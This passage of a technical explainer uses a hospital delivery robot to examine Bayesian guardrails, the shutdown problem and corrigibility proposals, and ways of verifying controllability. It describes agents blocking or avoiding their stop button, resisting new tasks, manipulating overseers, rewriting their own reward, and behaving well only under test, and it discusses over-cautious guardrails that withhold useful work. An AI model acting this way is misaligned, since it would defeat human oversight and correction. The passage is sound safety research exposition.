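The steering rule breaks this condition because it gives 75% at both 5 and −5. But a rule that steers the point to 0 satisfies the condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries exist, and the paper leaves open how many there are in realistic cases such as a hospital corridor, which may have few useful ones.

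### What the safety argument proves

The exact Bayesian posterior is invariant in this sense, but real training only approximates it. A network might acquire a goal by accident along the way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never releasing a prediction. (They measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).)

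They group predictors with similar training error into bands. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every step of training,

*probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

The dangerous share in each band is at most *C × R*, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If *C* is a trillion, the bound is 1, which makes it useless.

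The argument that *R* is small concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misclassify 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one faulty feature in a network, such as treating every politely worded message as harmless, could cause thousands of errors at once. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors have little effect on the training error.

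The argument for a small *C* is that no training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument is essential because rarity before training gives little protection by itself. In his talk, Bengio estimates that a random Go player has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding a winning series of moves, yet computers play Go extremely well because their training rewards winning. It is plausible that training does not similarly reward steering events when engineers use fixed recordings, but less plausible when they keep adjusting a model according to how well the hospital runs.

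Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that the posterior is invariant, and that the bound holds if a finite *C* exists. They argue for other claims without proving them, including that *R* and *C* are small and that factual statements keep their intended meanings. They also assume that the training data and starting beliefs are neutral, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe throughout the period of use. They report no experiments, and they specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. To test whether *R* is small, they suggest training many predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it.

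The theorem also doesn't protect against ordinary prediction errors, such as one wrong prediction about a wet floor that causes a robot to injure a patient. It concerns a world model that would keep steering the robot towards some outcome over many trips.

### Using the Predictor as a guardrail

The Predictor can also check another agent's actions. It estimates the probability of harm with and without the action, and the scaffold blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates that releasing this figure has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

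A threshold on the increase in risk can block plans that meet the hospital's 0.5% limit and allow plans that exceed it. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of a collision by 1 or more. If the robot's risk is 0.1% when parked and 0.4% when driving, the log-odds rise by 1.4, so the guardrail blocks driving. If the risk is 0.4% when parked in a busy doorway and 0.6% when driving, the log-odds rise by only 0.4, so the guardrail allows it. The hospital would have to keep its own limit as well.

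The evidence may also fit several theories that predict different levels of risk, and we may not know which one is right. Following the majority could mean rejecting the correct theory. Using the most pessimistic estimate of all would be safe, but any implausible theory could then block an action. The method in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the most pessimistic estimate among the theories that are credible enough.

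Suppose the robot is about to enter a shiny corridor, and the world model has three theories about the floor.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Normal grip | 95% | 0.1% |
| Slippery | 4% | 3% |
| Very slippery | 1% | 20% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is about 0.4%, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot go in. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least *α* times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With *α* = 0.02, it keeps the first two theories and estimates the risk at 3%, so the robot stays out.

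The guarantee depends on *α*. Let *p* be the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. If *α* is less than *δp*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every moment,

*true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept*

This works because the true theory generates the data, so its posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it never falls below *δp*, which is enough for the method to keep it. If *p* is 10% and the hospital wants 95% confidence, *α* has to be below 0.005. The method then also keeps the third theory, which is 99% likely to be false, and this raises the estimated risk to 20%.

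### When caution prevents useful work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chose one of ten options and received a random reward. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most attractive options were also the most dangerous. The agent began with 1,024 hypotheses about what determined the rewards, all considered equally likely.

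Over 10,000 games, guardrails with *α* close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, they rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. In between, the method performed about as well as averaging over the theories. In this game, a guarantee with 95% confidence requires an *α* below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing above about 0.001, so only very cautious guardrails come with a guarantee.

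The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. LawZero's more general answer is that a system should abstain when it is uncertain and the stakes are high. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their analysis assumes withholding is the conservative option. That isn't always true in a hospital, where a patient may be harmed if the medicine doesn't arrive. The robot would need a better fallback than staying in the pharmacy, such as calling a porter.

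### If training falls short of the posterior

LawZero proposes leaving a margin for approximation errors. If the Predictor's estimates were always within 0.1 percentage points of the posterior, the hospital could enforce its 0.5% limit by rejecting any plan with an estimated risk above 0.4%. But the paper assumes only that large errors become rare among the questions people ask when using the Predictor. A planner's search can find rare errors (see section 6), so the margin would have to cover the errors on the plans the search selects.

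The exact posterior can also be wrong. If the dataset contains too little information about wet floors, a perfect Bayesian calculation may still underestimate their danger.

A network could also contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Bengio argues that this might still happen with enough data and computing power, but that people could trust the system when it was highly confident. Asked what might be the hardest part of the project, he said that the meanings of the latent variables might drift. If "the corridor is clear" came to mean "no one has reported an obstruction", the system's probabilities could be accurate, but for a different claim.

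### If a planner brings the goals back

Any agent that delivers medicine needs a goal, so attaching a planner to a disinterested Predictor produces a goal-directed system. LawZero accepts this, but replies that the goals would be in explicit code, which people can read and change, and that the Predictor could check each action. This is a good reply for the hospital robot, whose task cost is a short piece of code. It is weaker if engineers add a learned critic, because nobody would have written down that network's goals either.

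The safety theorem doesn't cover the combined system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work. The 2024 paper also lists as an open problem how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the guardrail's estimates.

Even with perfect predictions from a disinterested world model, the planner would still have the incentive to avoid shutdown described in section 4, because the model would predict that pressing the stop button makes the medicine late.

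## Will the agent accept a stop command or a new task?

An engineer can easily swap the task of a planning agent. If a nurse wants a robot to take medicine to ward 9 instead of ward 6, a program replaces one task cost with another, and the planner uses the new one from its next cycle. A stop command can override the planner's output with an instruction to brake. But while the robot is still planning for ward 6, its world model may predict that somebody could redirect or stop it, and the planner can then find actions that prevent this.

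### When a planner works against its stop button

Suppose a completed delivery is worth 1 point and a failed one 0. The world model predicts a 10% chance that a supervisor will press the stop button on the way. The robot could block the button by keeping that side of its body against the wall, but this would slow it down and lower its score by 0.02 points. Leaving the button accessible has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and blocking it has an expected score of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the planner blocks it.

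In general, the agent gains by disabling the button if the chance of a press, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than the value it loses by doing so. Here any chance above 2% is enough. This is a small case of instrumental convergence (section 4). Arbital's *Shutdown problem* gives a similar example of an AI that has to bring someone coffee.

The same calculation applies to a new task. If the planner scores the future by the robot's current task, a trip that ends on ward 9 scores 0, even if it satisfies the nurses there. The robot then has a reason to avoid anyone who might redirect it.

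The planner will resist a stop command or a new task only if the world model predicts the command and its effect, the planner scores the predicted outcome by the current task, and the robot has an easy enough way to interfere. The systems in section 2 probably don't meet the first condition, since they plan a few steps at a time in scenes where nobody interrupts them. But a hospital could create the problem by accident if it trains the world model on recordings of ordinary working days. The model may learn that robots near the supervisor's desk often stand still for several minutes. The planner would then favour routes that avoid the desk, even though its code contains nothing about a stop button.

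*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. The theorem concerns an agent that can prevent a press of its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six conditions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button. A task cost that measures only the delivery satisfies this condition.

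An agent's willingness to accept a stop command matters more when the agent has ways to resist it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that simple agents are easy to switch off, and that the problem begins when an agent can consider options such as disabling its shutdown button or manipulating its programmers. A delivery robot without arms can't rewire a button that cuts the power to its motors, but it can still stay out of reach of anyone trying to press it.

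### What Soares and colleagues ask for

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. They studied shutdown as the simplest case and listed five requirements for the agent's utility function, the score it tries to maximise:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
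- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising the agent for tampering with the button, because the agent would still gain by staying on and so would search for methods that the definition of tampering doesn't cover. If the hospital penalised the robot for hiding its button against a wall, for example, the planner might instead choose a corridor where no supervisor works. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that has no incentive to search for such methods.

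### Paying the agent when someone stops it

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, is meant to remove the agent's incentive to disable the button by compensating it for a shutdown. If the robot receives 1 point when someone stops it, leaving the button alone scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and disabling it still scores 0.98, so the planner now leaves the button alone.

The reward for a button press has to be between 0.8 and about 1.02 points. Below that range, the robot still does better by disabling the button. Above it, the robot does better by giving up 0.02 points to make sure that someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. They warn that an agent whose reward is too high, and who can't reach its own button, might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

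The timing of the calculation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version that rewards the agent with the score it expects once it has reached the point where someone can stop it. Suppose that by then the robot is running late and has only a 30% chance of success. The reward is 0.3 points, so leaving the button alone scores 0.93, and the robot disables it.

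A better version calculates the payment for each action *a* in advance. Let *N* be the score for normal work and *S* the score for shutting down properly. The agent receives *N* if nobody presses the button and *S + f(a)* if somebody does, where

*f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]*

The expected total is then *E[N | no press, a]* in both cases. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will.

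This certainty causes the method's main failure. Suppose the wire to the stop button has come loose, and reporting the fault would lower the robot's score from 1 to 0.99. The robot will ignore the fault. For the same reason, if the robot sends a second robot to help, it will not accept even the smallest delay to make sure people can stop the helper. This holds however badly *S* rates a helper that keeps going, because *f* compensates for the loss.

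A second failure comes from the words "no press" in the formula. Suppose the lift works half the time and the delivery fails without it. A robot that waits to see whether the lift works scores 0.5. But if it arranges for someone to stop it whenever the lift is broken, the lift works in every case without a press, and the plan scores 1. The robot might therefore block a doorway when the lift is broken until somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this. They consider the failure to maintain the button harder to fix, because an agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximiser before a press can't also work to keep the button functioning.

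Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt defined a related property called shutdown instructability in *Human Control* (2023). The agent must obey a stop command, it must leave people vigilant enough to give one when carrying on would be harmful, and stopping must not itself do harm. They proved that utility indifference gives a weak form of this property if the agent's plans leave the person vigilant and able to stop it and any agents it has built, the agent treats every instruction as possible, and it loses nothing by being cautious. The hospital would have to ensure most of these conditions by other means, so the theorem is more useful as a checklist than as a reason to trust the robot.

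### Planning as if the command will never come

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes changing the world model that the agent uses for planning instead of its score. In this model, pressing the stop button does nothing. Leaving the button alone therefore scores 1 and disabling it scores 0.98, so the planner has no direct reason to interfere. In the real hospital, code outside the planner monitors the button and stops the robot.

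Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a quantity *X* in its planning model, such as the state of the button, if its expected score stays the same when the rule that determines *X* is replaced with any other rule. Indifference is guaranteed if, in a diagram of causes and effects, no path of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through *X* to its score. Engineers can check for such a path more easily than they can check a balancing term like *f*.

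The method also covers new tasks. An agent that scores the future by its present task resists being given a new one, but an agent that scores each future moment by whatever task it has then may be worse. Holtman describes an agent of the second kind that can either make 10 paperclips or type a new reward function into its own input terminal that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points for anything. It types in the new function, and it would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. A hospital robot like this would score higher by persuading the nurse to change "deliver to ward 9" to "stay where you are". Holtman's safer agent reads its present task from the terminal and plans as if that task will never change. When a new task arrives, the agent uses it in the next planning cycle.

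This suits a planning agent, which has a separate world model that engineers can modify. But a learned latent state has no labelled entry for the stop button, so engineers could instead train the world model with the stop signal as an extra input, and set that input to "no stop" during planning. However, supervisors mostly stop a robot when an accident looks likely, so most recorded trips without a stop were safe. The model could learn that a trip without a stop is a safe trip, and underestimate the risk of every plan. To correct this, it would need examples of dangerous situations in which nobody pressed the button, and a hospital should have very few.

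Holtman lists other ways the design can fail. The agent may have an indirect reason to control the button, for example if it plans to threaten people who could stop it first. It may also take the input terminal apart for scrap metal, because it is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to its parts. He suggests putting the terminal far away and keeping cheaper metal nearby. In simulations from his earlier work, the people in the agent's planning model attacked the agent because their input terminal didn't work, and this made the agent behave strangely in the real world. He concludes that no design can eliminate the risk, and recommends several independent safeguards, including a limit on how long the agent runs.

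### Treating the command as information

A third approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If *u* is the plan's value to the person, and she knows this value and chooses well, these options are worth

*E[u]*, *0* and *E[max(u, 0)]*

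Suppose a robot has planned a route, and a nurse can press a button to stop it. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off or let the nurse decide. If she stops it only when the route would do harm, letting her decide never has a lower expected score than the other two options. For example, say the robot is 98% sure that its route is fine and worth 1 point, a harmful route is worth −3, and stopping is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.06 = 0.92, and letting the nurse decide has an expected score of 0.98, so the robot has a reason to keep her button working.

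If the nurse also stops one good trip in ten by mistake, letting her decide scores only 0.88, and the robot does better by ignoring her. The robot also has no reason to let her decide if it is already certain whether a trip is good. A planner with a fixed task cost has this certainty because it treats that cost as the correct measure of success.

Uncertainty also doesn't help if engineers make a mistake in how the agent learns what people want. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would be willing to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it giving out drugs. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that an agent that learns its goal from people's corrections has an incentive to manipulate them into giving corrections that make its goal easier to achieve.

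Thorstad is more optimistic about agents that understand requests. He compares them to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. He argues that an agent should treat an emphatic request to stop as evidence that something terrible may happen, and that an agent with any respect for human preferences won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. He reads Thornley's theorem as describing what the agent prefers before anyone has made a request. He says further assumptions are needed to support the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people couldn't shut it down.

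Like his argument in section 4, this reply applies less well to the hospital robot, because the robot's hard-coded task cost has no term for respecting requests. Its world model might learn that a collision is more likely after someone shouts "stop", but only if the recordings include robots that kept going.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* says that an agent whose goal is obedience should care about future instructions as well as present ones, so that it doesn't switch off its phone to avoid a change of plan. But an agent can't follow future instructions after it has shut down, so caring about them conflicts with stopping on command. The essay doesn't resolve this conflict.

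### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

Even an agent that doesn't predict stops may learn to avoid them. If supervisors often stop the robot in the main corridor, a critic trained with reinforcement learning may come to rate that corridor poorly.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with safely interruptible agents. Their condition is that despite the interruptions, the agent must end up learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. Q-learning, a standard method, satisfies this under suitable conditions because it updates its estimates with

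*r + γ max Q(s′, a′)*

where *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is the discount factor from section 6, and *Q(s′, a′)* is the estimated value of taking action *a′* in the next state *s′*. The formula uses the best next action, even if a supervisor forced the agent to take a different one. Methods that use the action actually taken can learn to avoid interruptions, though Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify one of them.

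In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues used a grid puzzle to test whether agents would avoid being interrupted. An agent that learned from its actual actions took a detour to press a button that disabled the interruptions, while one based on Q-learning did not try to avoid them. The result is encouraging for a robot's critic or learned policy, but it doesn't help with a planner whose world model predicts that the supervisor will press the stop button.

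### Agents that don't compare short runs with long ones

Thornley's own solution is to remove the preference his theorem relies on. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. In a ten-minute run, the agent would rather deliver the medicine than drop it, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run and a two-minute run. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent is neutral, meaning roughly that it never sacrifices anything to change how likely each length is.

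In the stop button example, disabling the button lowers the robot's score by 0.02 points whether the run is short or long. The only advantage of disabling it is that a long run becomes more likely, and a neutral agent ignores that, so it leaves the button alone.

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward that trains this behaviour, and tried it on simple agents in grid worlds. The agent plays many rounds in the same environment. In round *i*, it receives

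*λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length)*

where *λ* is between 0 and 1, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *n* is how often the agent has already chosen the length it picks now. Suppose there are two lengths, *λ* is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row. In the fifth round, the multiplier is 0.81 for another long run and 1.23 for a short one. The agent earns most by mixing the lengths evenly and doing as well as it can within each.

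*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks in grid worlds and to language models. In the grid worlds, a neutrality score of 1 means the agent picks between two lengths with equal probability. The new agents scored about 0.75 in unfamiliar grids, and ordinary agents scored 0. The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents.

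The language-model results are weaker. In October 2026, an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the earlier results. The researchers reran the tests on four models. In one example question, a model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case it would score 9. The model can spend effort to change the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work would then score only 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. Spending the effort raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score for both shutdown times, so a neutral agent would decline.

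After this training, the share of answers in which the models gave something up to influence the shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The models still did so in 66% to 93% of answers. The reduction was larger, at 17 to 27 points, when they had little to gain. The training moved their choices towards neutrality but did not make them neutral. The models were answering written questions rather than facing a real shutdown.

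Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to reach a second coin, while a neutral one presses it half the time, even if the extra steps offer a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, and the researchers plan to test this.

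For the hospital robot, a flat battery might count as a shutdown. A neutral robot would then have no reason to detour to its charger, so it would depend on the fixed charging rule from section 3. Neutrality also doesn't cover a change of task, because the robot may still prefer one trip to another of the same length. For example, it may prefer a ten-minute trip to ward 6 over a ten-minute trip to ward 9, and use resources to avoid the nurse who wants to change its task.

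### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five scores instead of one. In order of priority, they are deference to people, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a higher score. In our example, the agent would then leave the stop button working, because disabling it gains 0.08 points on the task but lowers a higher-ranked score.

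Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game, and extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the learned scores have small errors and the planner is slightly imperfect, the theorem still limits the probability of a violation. These are mathematical guarantees about a model, so their value depends on how large the errors are in practice. A score can have a small average error and still be badly wrong on the plans that a search selects (section 6). Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether a hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility.

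A strict ranking can also leave the agent no time for its task. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that puts preserving shutdown above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that people can switch it off. If each check made the hospital robot slightly more certain that its button works, and this certainty ranked above delivering medicine, the robot would never leave the pharmacy. The higher-ranked scores therefore need a cap, like the one on the delivery score in section 4.

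Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a different objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their agent favours actions that leave people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals. A working stop button lets a nurse do things she otherwise couldn't, so the agent has a reason to repair a loose wire in the button, which utility indifference doesn't give it. Heitzig and Potham work through the effects in simple examples and claim only that the objective might be safer than aiming directly at an outcome.

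The weakness is that the agent itself calculates what gives people power. If its world model predicts that the ward can do more with the robot running, the objective could favour ignoring the nurse's command. The hospital would need the command to work in exactly those cases.

### Stopping safely halfway

A robot that accepts every command can still do harm by stopping in the wrong place. If it halts in a lift doorway, the doors can't close and a patient on a stretcher may have to wait. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is constructing a building when the shutdown signal comes. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

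The machine safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power, and in category 2 it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. A hospital robot could have a red button that cuts the motors and applies the brakes, and a "park" command that sends it to a safe place first. Holtman's design allows for a command like "park", since a prepared shutdown routine can replace the instruction to do nothing.

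The park command lets the robot keep moving after someone has told it to stop, so the command needs narrow limits. If the ordinary planner chose the safe place, it might choose ward 6 and deliver the medicine on the way. The hospital should instead use a separate routine that has no task cost, chooses from a fixed list of parking bays and has a time limit, such as 30 seconds. The red button must also work while the robot is parking.

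The planner also has to keep parking possible. If it plans as if nobody will ever stop the robot, its plans may not do this, so engineers would have to add a guardrail. The guardrail could require that the parking routine can reach a bay within 30 seconds from every predicted state while staying within the collision limit. A lift ride with 20 seconds left passes if there is a bay 8 seconds from the door. A service tunnel whose middle is a minute from the nearest bay fails, even if the tunnel is almost empty. This extends the recoverable-state requirement in section 5, which was only that the robot could remain safe.

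Stopping the robot may not stop what it has started. If it has called a lift or asked a second robot for help, the parking routine has to cancel those requests, so the software should keep a list of them outside the planner. Somebody also has to learn that the medicine isn't coming, and a box of opioids can't be left unattended in a parking bay.

Stopping a software task partway can also be unsafe. Suppose an agent orders a drug by reserving a pack, charging the ward's budget and sending the order to the supplier. If someone stops it after the second step, the ward has paid for a drug that was never ordered. Within a single database, programmers solve this with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all. When the steps involve several organisations, the agent needs a way to reverse each one, prepared in advance, such as a refund for the charge. A message to a patient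 can't be reversed, so the agent should send it last, after a pause in which people can still stop it.

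## How could controllability be verified?

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. For the hospital robot, the specification might require that each delivery have at most a 0.5% chance of a collision, and that the robot always start braking within half a second of a stop command. Engineers can test whether the robot meets these requirements by running it many times and counting the failures, or they can try to prove that it does from a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings.

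### How far testing goes

If every trip carries the same independent risk *p* of a collision, the chance of *n* trips without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 3/*n* this is about 5%, so *n* trips without a collision support the claim that the risk is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is why the hospital in section 1 needed about 600 collision-free trips to support its 0.5% limit.

Verifying a collision risk of one in a million per trip would take about 3 million trips without a collision. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would need 82 years, and a thousand such robots would need a month. A single collision raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. If engineers update the planner or the world model, the count starts again, because the earlier trips tested different software.

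In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the rule above, a million miles without an intervention supports that limit with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles. They add that the inference may stop holding if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. Similarly, hospital staff might keep away from a new robot in its first month but step in front of it a year later.

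Testers can also miss failures that others soon find. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable agent might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Stop commands are easier to test than collisions because an engineer can press the stop button as often as she likes. But 3,000 successful stops in an empty corridor are weak evidence that a robot will stop when it is late delivering an urgent drug, which is when plans that avoid the button have the greatest advantage.

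Knowing how a system is built can reduce the number of tests engineers need. Suppose the robot has two sensors that detect people, and each misses one person in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person one time in a million, and the hospital needs about 3,000 tests without a miss for each sensor instead of 3 million for the pair. But two cameras in a dark corridor tend to miss the same people, so the engineers also need evidence that the misses are independent.

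### Testing what instructions can achieve

A hospital also has to know whether people can get the robot to do what they want. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test this for generative models, which produce text or images. In the paper, a result is reachable from a starting situation if some instruction produces it. A model is controllable over a set of results if all of them are reachable from every starting situation. Like Kalman's definition, this one requires only that a suitable instruction exists.

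Say the hospital wants to know which of ten wards a nurse can send the robot to by typing instructions. It samples instructions and records where the robot goes. Let *N* be the number of possible results, and ignore any result that fewer than a share *p* of the instructions produce. To find all the others with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the hospital needs at least *N* samples, and at least

*ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)*

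With *N* = 10, *p* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.001, this comes to 917. The hospital repeats the test from other randomly chosen starting situations and keeps only the wards that the robot reached from all of them. A second formula gives the number of starting situations. With 57 of them, or about 52,000 trials in total, the hospital can be about 90% confident in its list of wards that nurses can reach from at least 90% of starting situations, within a small error it sets in advance. The method works for any model because it uses only inputs and outputs.

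Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for text of a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave them feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none could reach the whole range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot the target, even though the feedback included both the requested formality and the formality they had produced. Results also varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request, while the best image model was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for 0 to 20.

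Larger models did better, so these results may not apply to the far larger models now in use. The method also has limits that matter more for safety. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of instruction and starting situation that the testers sampled. It also ignores rare results, and at a threshold of 1 in 100 it would ignore most accidents. A ward can count as reachable even if a nurse wouldn't type the instruction that gets the robot there, so Cheng and colleagues separately measure how closely results match requests.

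### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in safety-critical AI. They compare the situation to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs called Guaranteed Safe AI, which have three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They also rank possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked.

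| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models that people can test against scientific ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties; 4: logical rules whose terms neural networks interpret; 5: rules that an AI assembles from parts people have audited | 6: comprehensive hand-written rules; 7: everything people might want in every context |
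| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: no guarantee; 1 to 3: tests, from improvised to partly randomised | 4 and 5: automated searches for failures; 6 and 7: searches that would cover every input, given unlimited time | 8: a search with a known coverage after a finite time; 9: a proved upper limit on the chance of failure; 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. By these rankings, the learned world models in section 2 appear to be at level 1. The rules that Waldner and colleagues checked with probes are close to level 4, and the hospital's 600 clean trips are at level 1 or 2 of the verifier ladder. A high level in one part can't compensate for a low level in another. For example, a perfect proof about a black-box simulator limits the risk only inside the simulator.

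The framework suits planning agents, which already have a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. People may therefore find a model of a hospital easier to understand than the behaviour of an agent that works well in one, though Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the reverse could be true in some domains.

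### A certificate for one hazard

Verifiers at the top levels often rely on a certificate, a mathematical object that takes little computation to check and whose existence proves that a property holds in a given model. Suppose the robot is on a polished floor near the top of a staircase. Each second it moves one step towards the stairs with probability 0.3 and one step away with probability 0.7. It starts five steps from the edge, and the hospital wants to know the chance that it ever goes over the edge.

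The robot could reach the edge after 5 seconds or after 5,000, so nobody can check every path. Instead, an engineer proposes a function of the distance *x* from the edge:

*B(x) = (3/7)^x*

This function is never negative, and it equals 1 at the edge, where *x* = 0. Anywhere else, its average value after the next step is

*0.3 × (3/7)^(x−1) + 0.7 × (3/7)^(x+1) = (0.7 + 0.3) × (3/7)^x = B(x)*

so *B* never rises on average. After any number of steps, its average over all possible paths is therefore no higher than its starting value, *B(5)*. Each path that has reached the edge contributes 1 to this average, and every other path contributes at least 0. The share of paths that have reached the edge can't be higher than the average, so the risk is at most *B(5)* = (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%.

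This bound holds for any number of steps, whereas the error bounds in section 6 grew with the length of the plan. It also shows that the robot has to be farther from the stairs for the hospital to meet a 0.5% limit. Five steps away is too close, but from seven steps the risk is at most about 0.27%.

The proof holds for the model, and the model may be wrong. If the floor is more slippery than the engineers thought and the true probability is 0.35, the risk from five steps is (0.35/0.65)⁵, or about 4.5%, which is more than three times the certified figure. A checker that received the new probability would reject the certificate, because *B* would then rise by about 9.5% per step on average. But the checker cannot detect that the floor differs from the model.

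Engineers can leave a margin for this. The function (7/13)^*x* doesn't rise on average for any probability up to 0.35, so it is a valid certificate even if they know only that the true probability is below 0.35. With this margin, the robot must stay nine steps from the edge to meet the limit, instead of seven.

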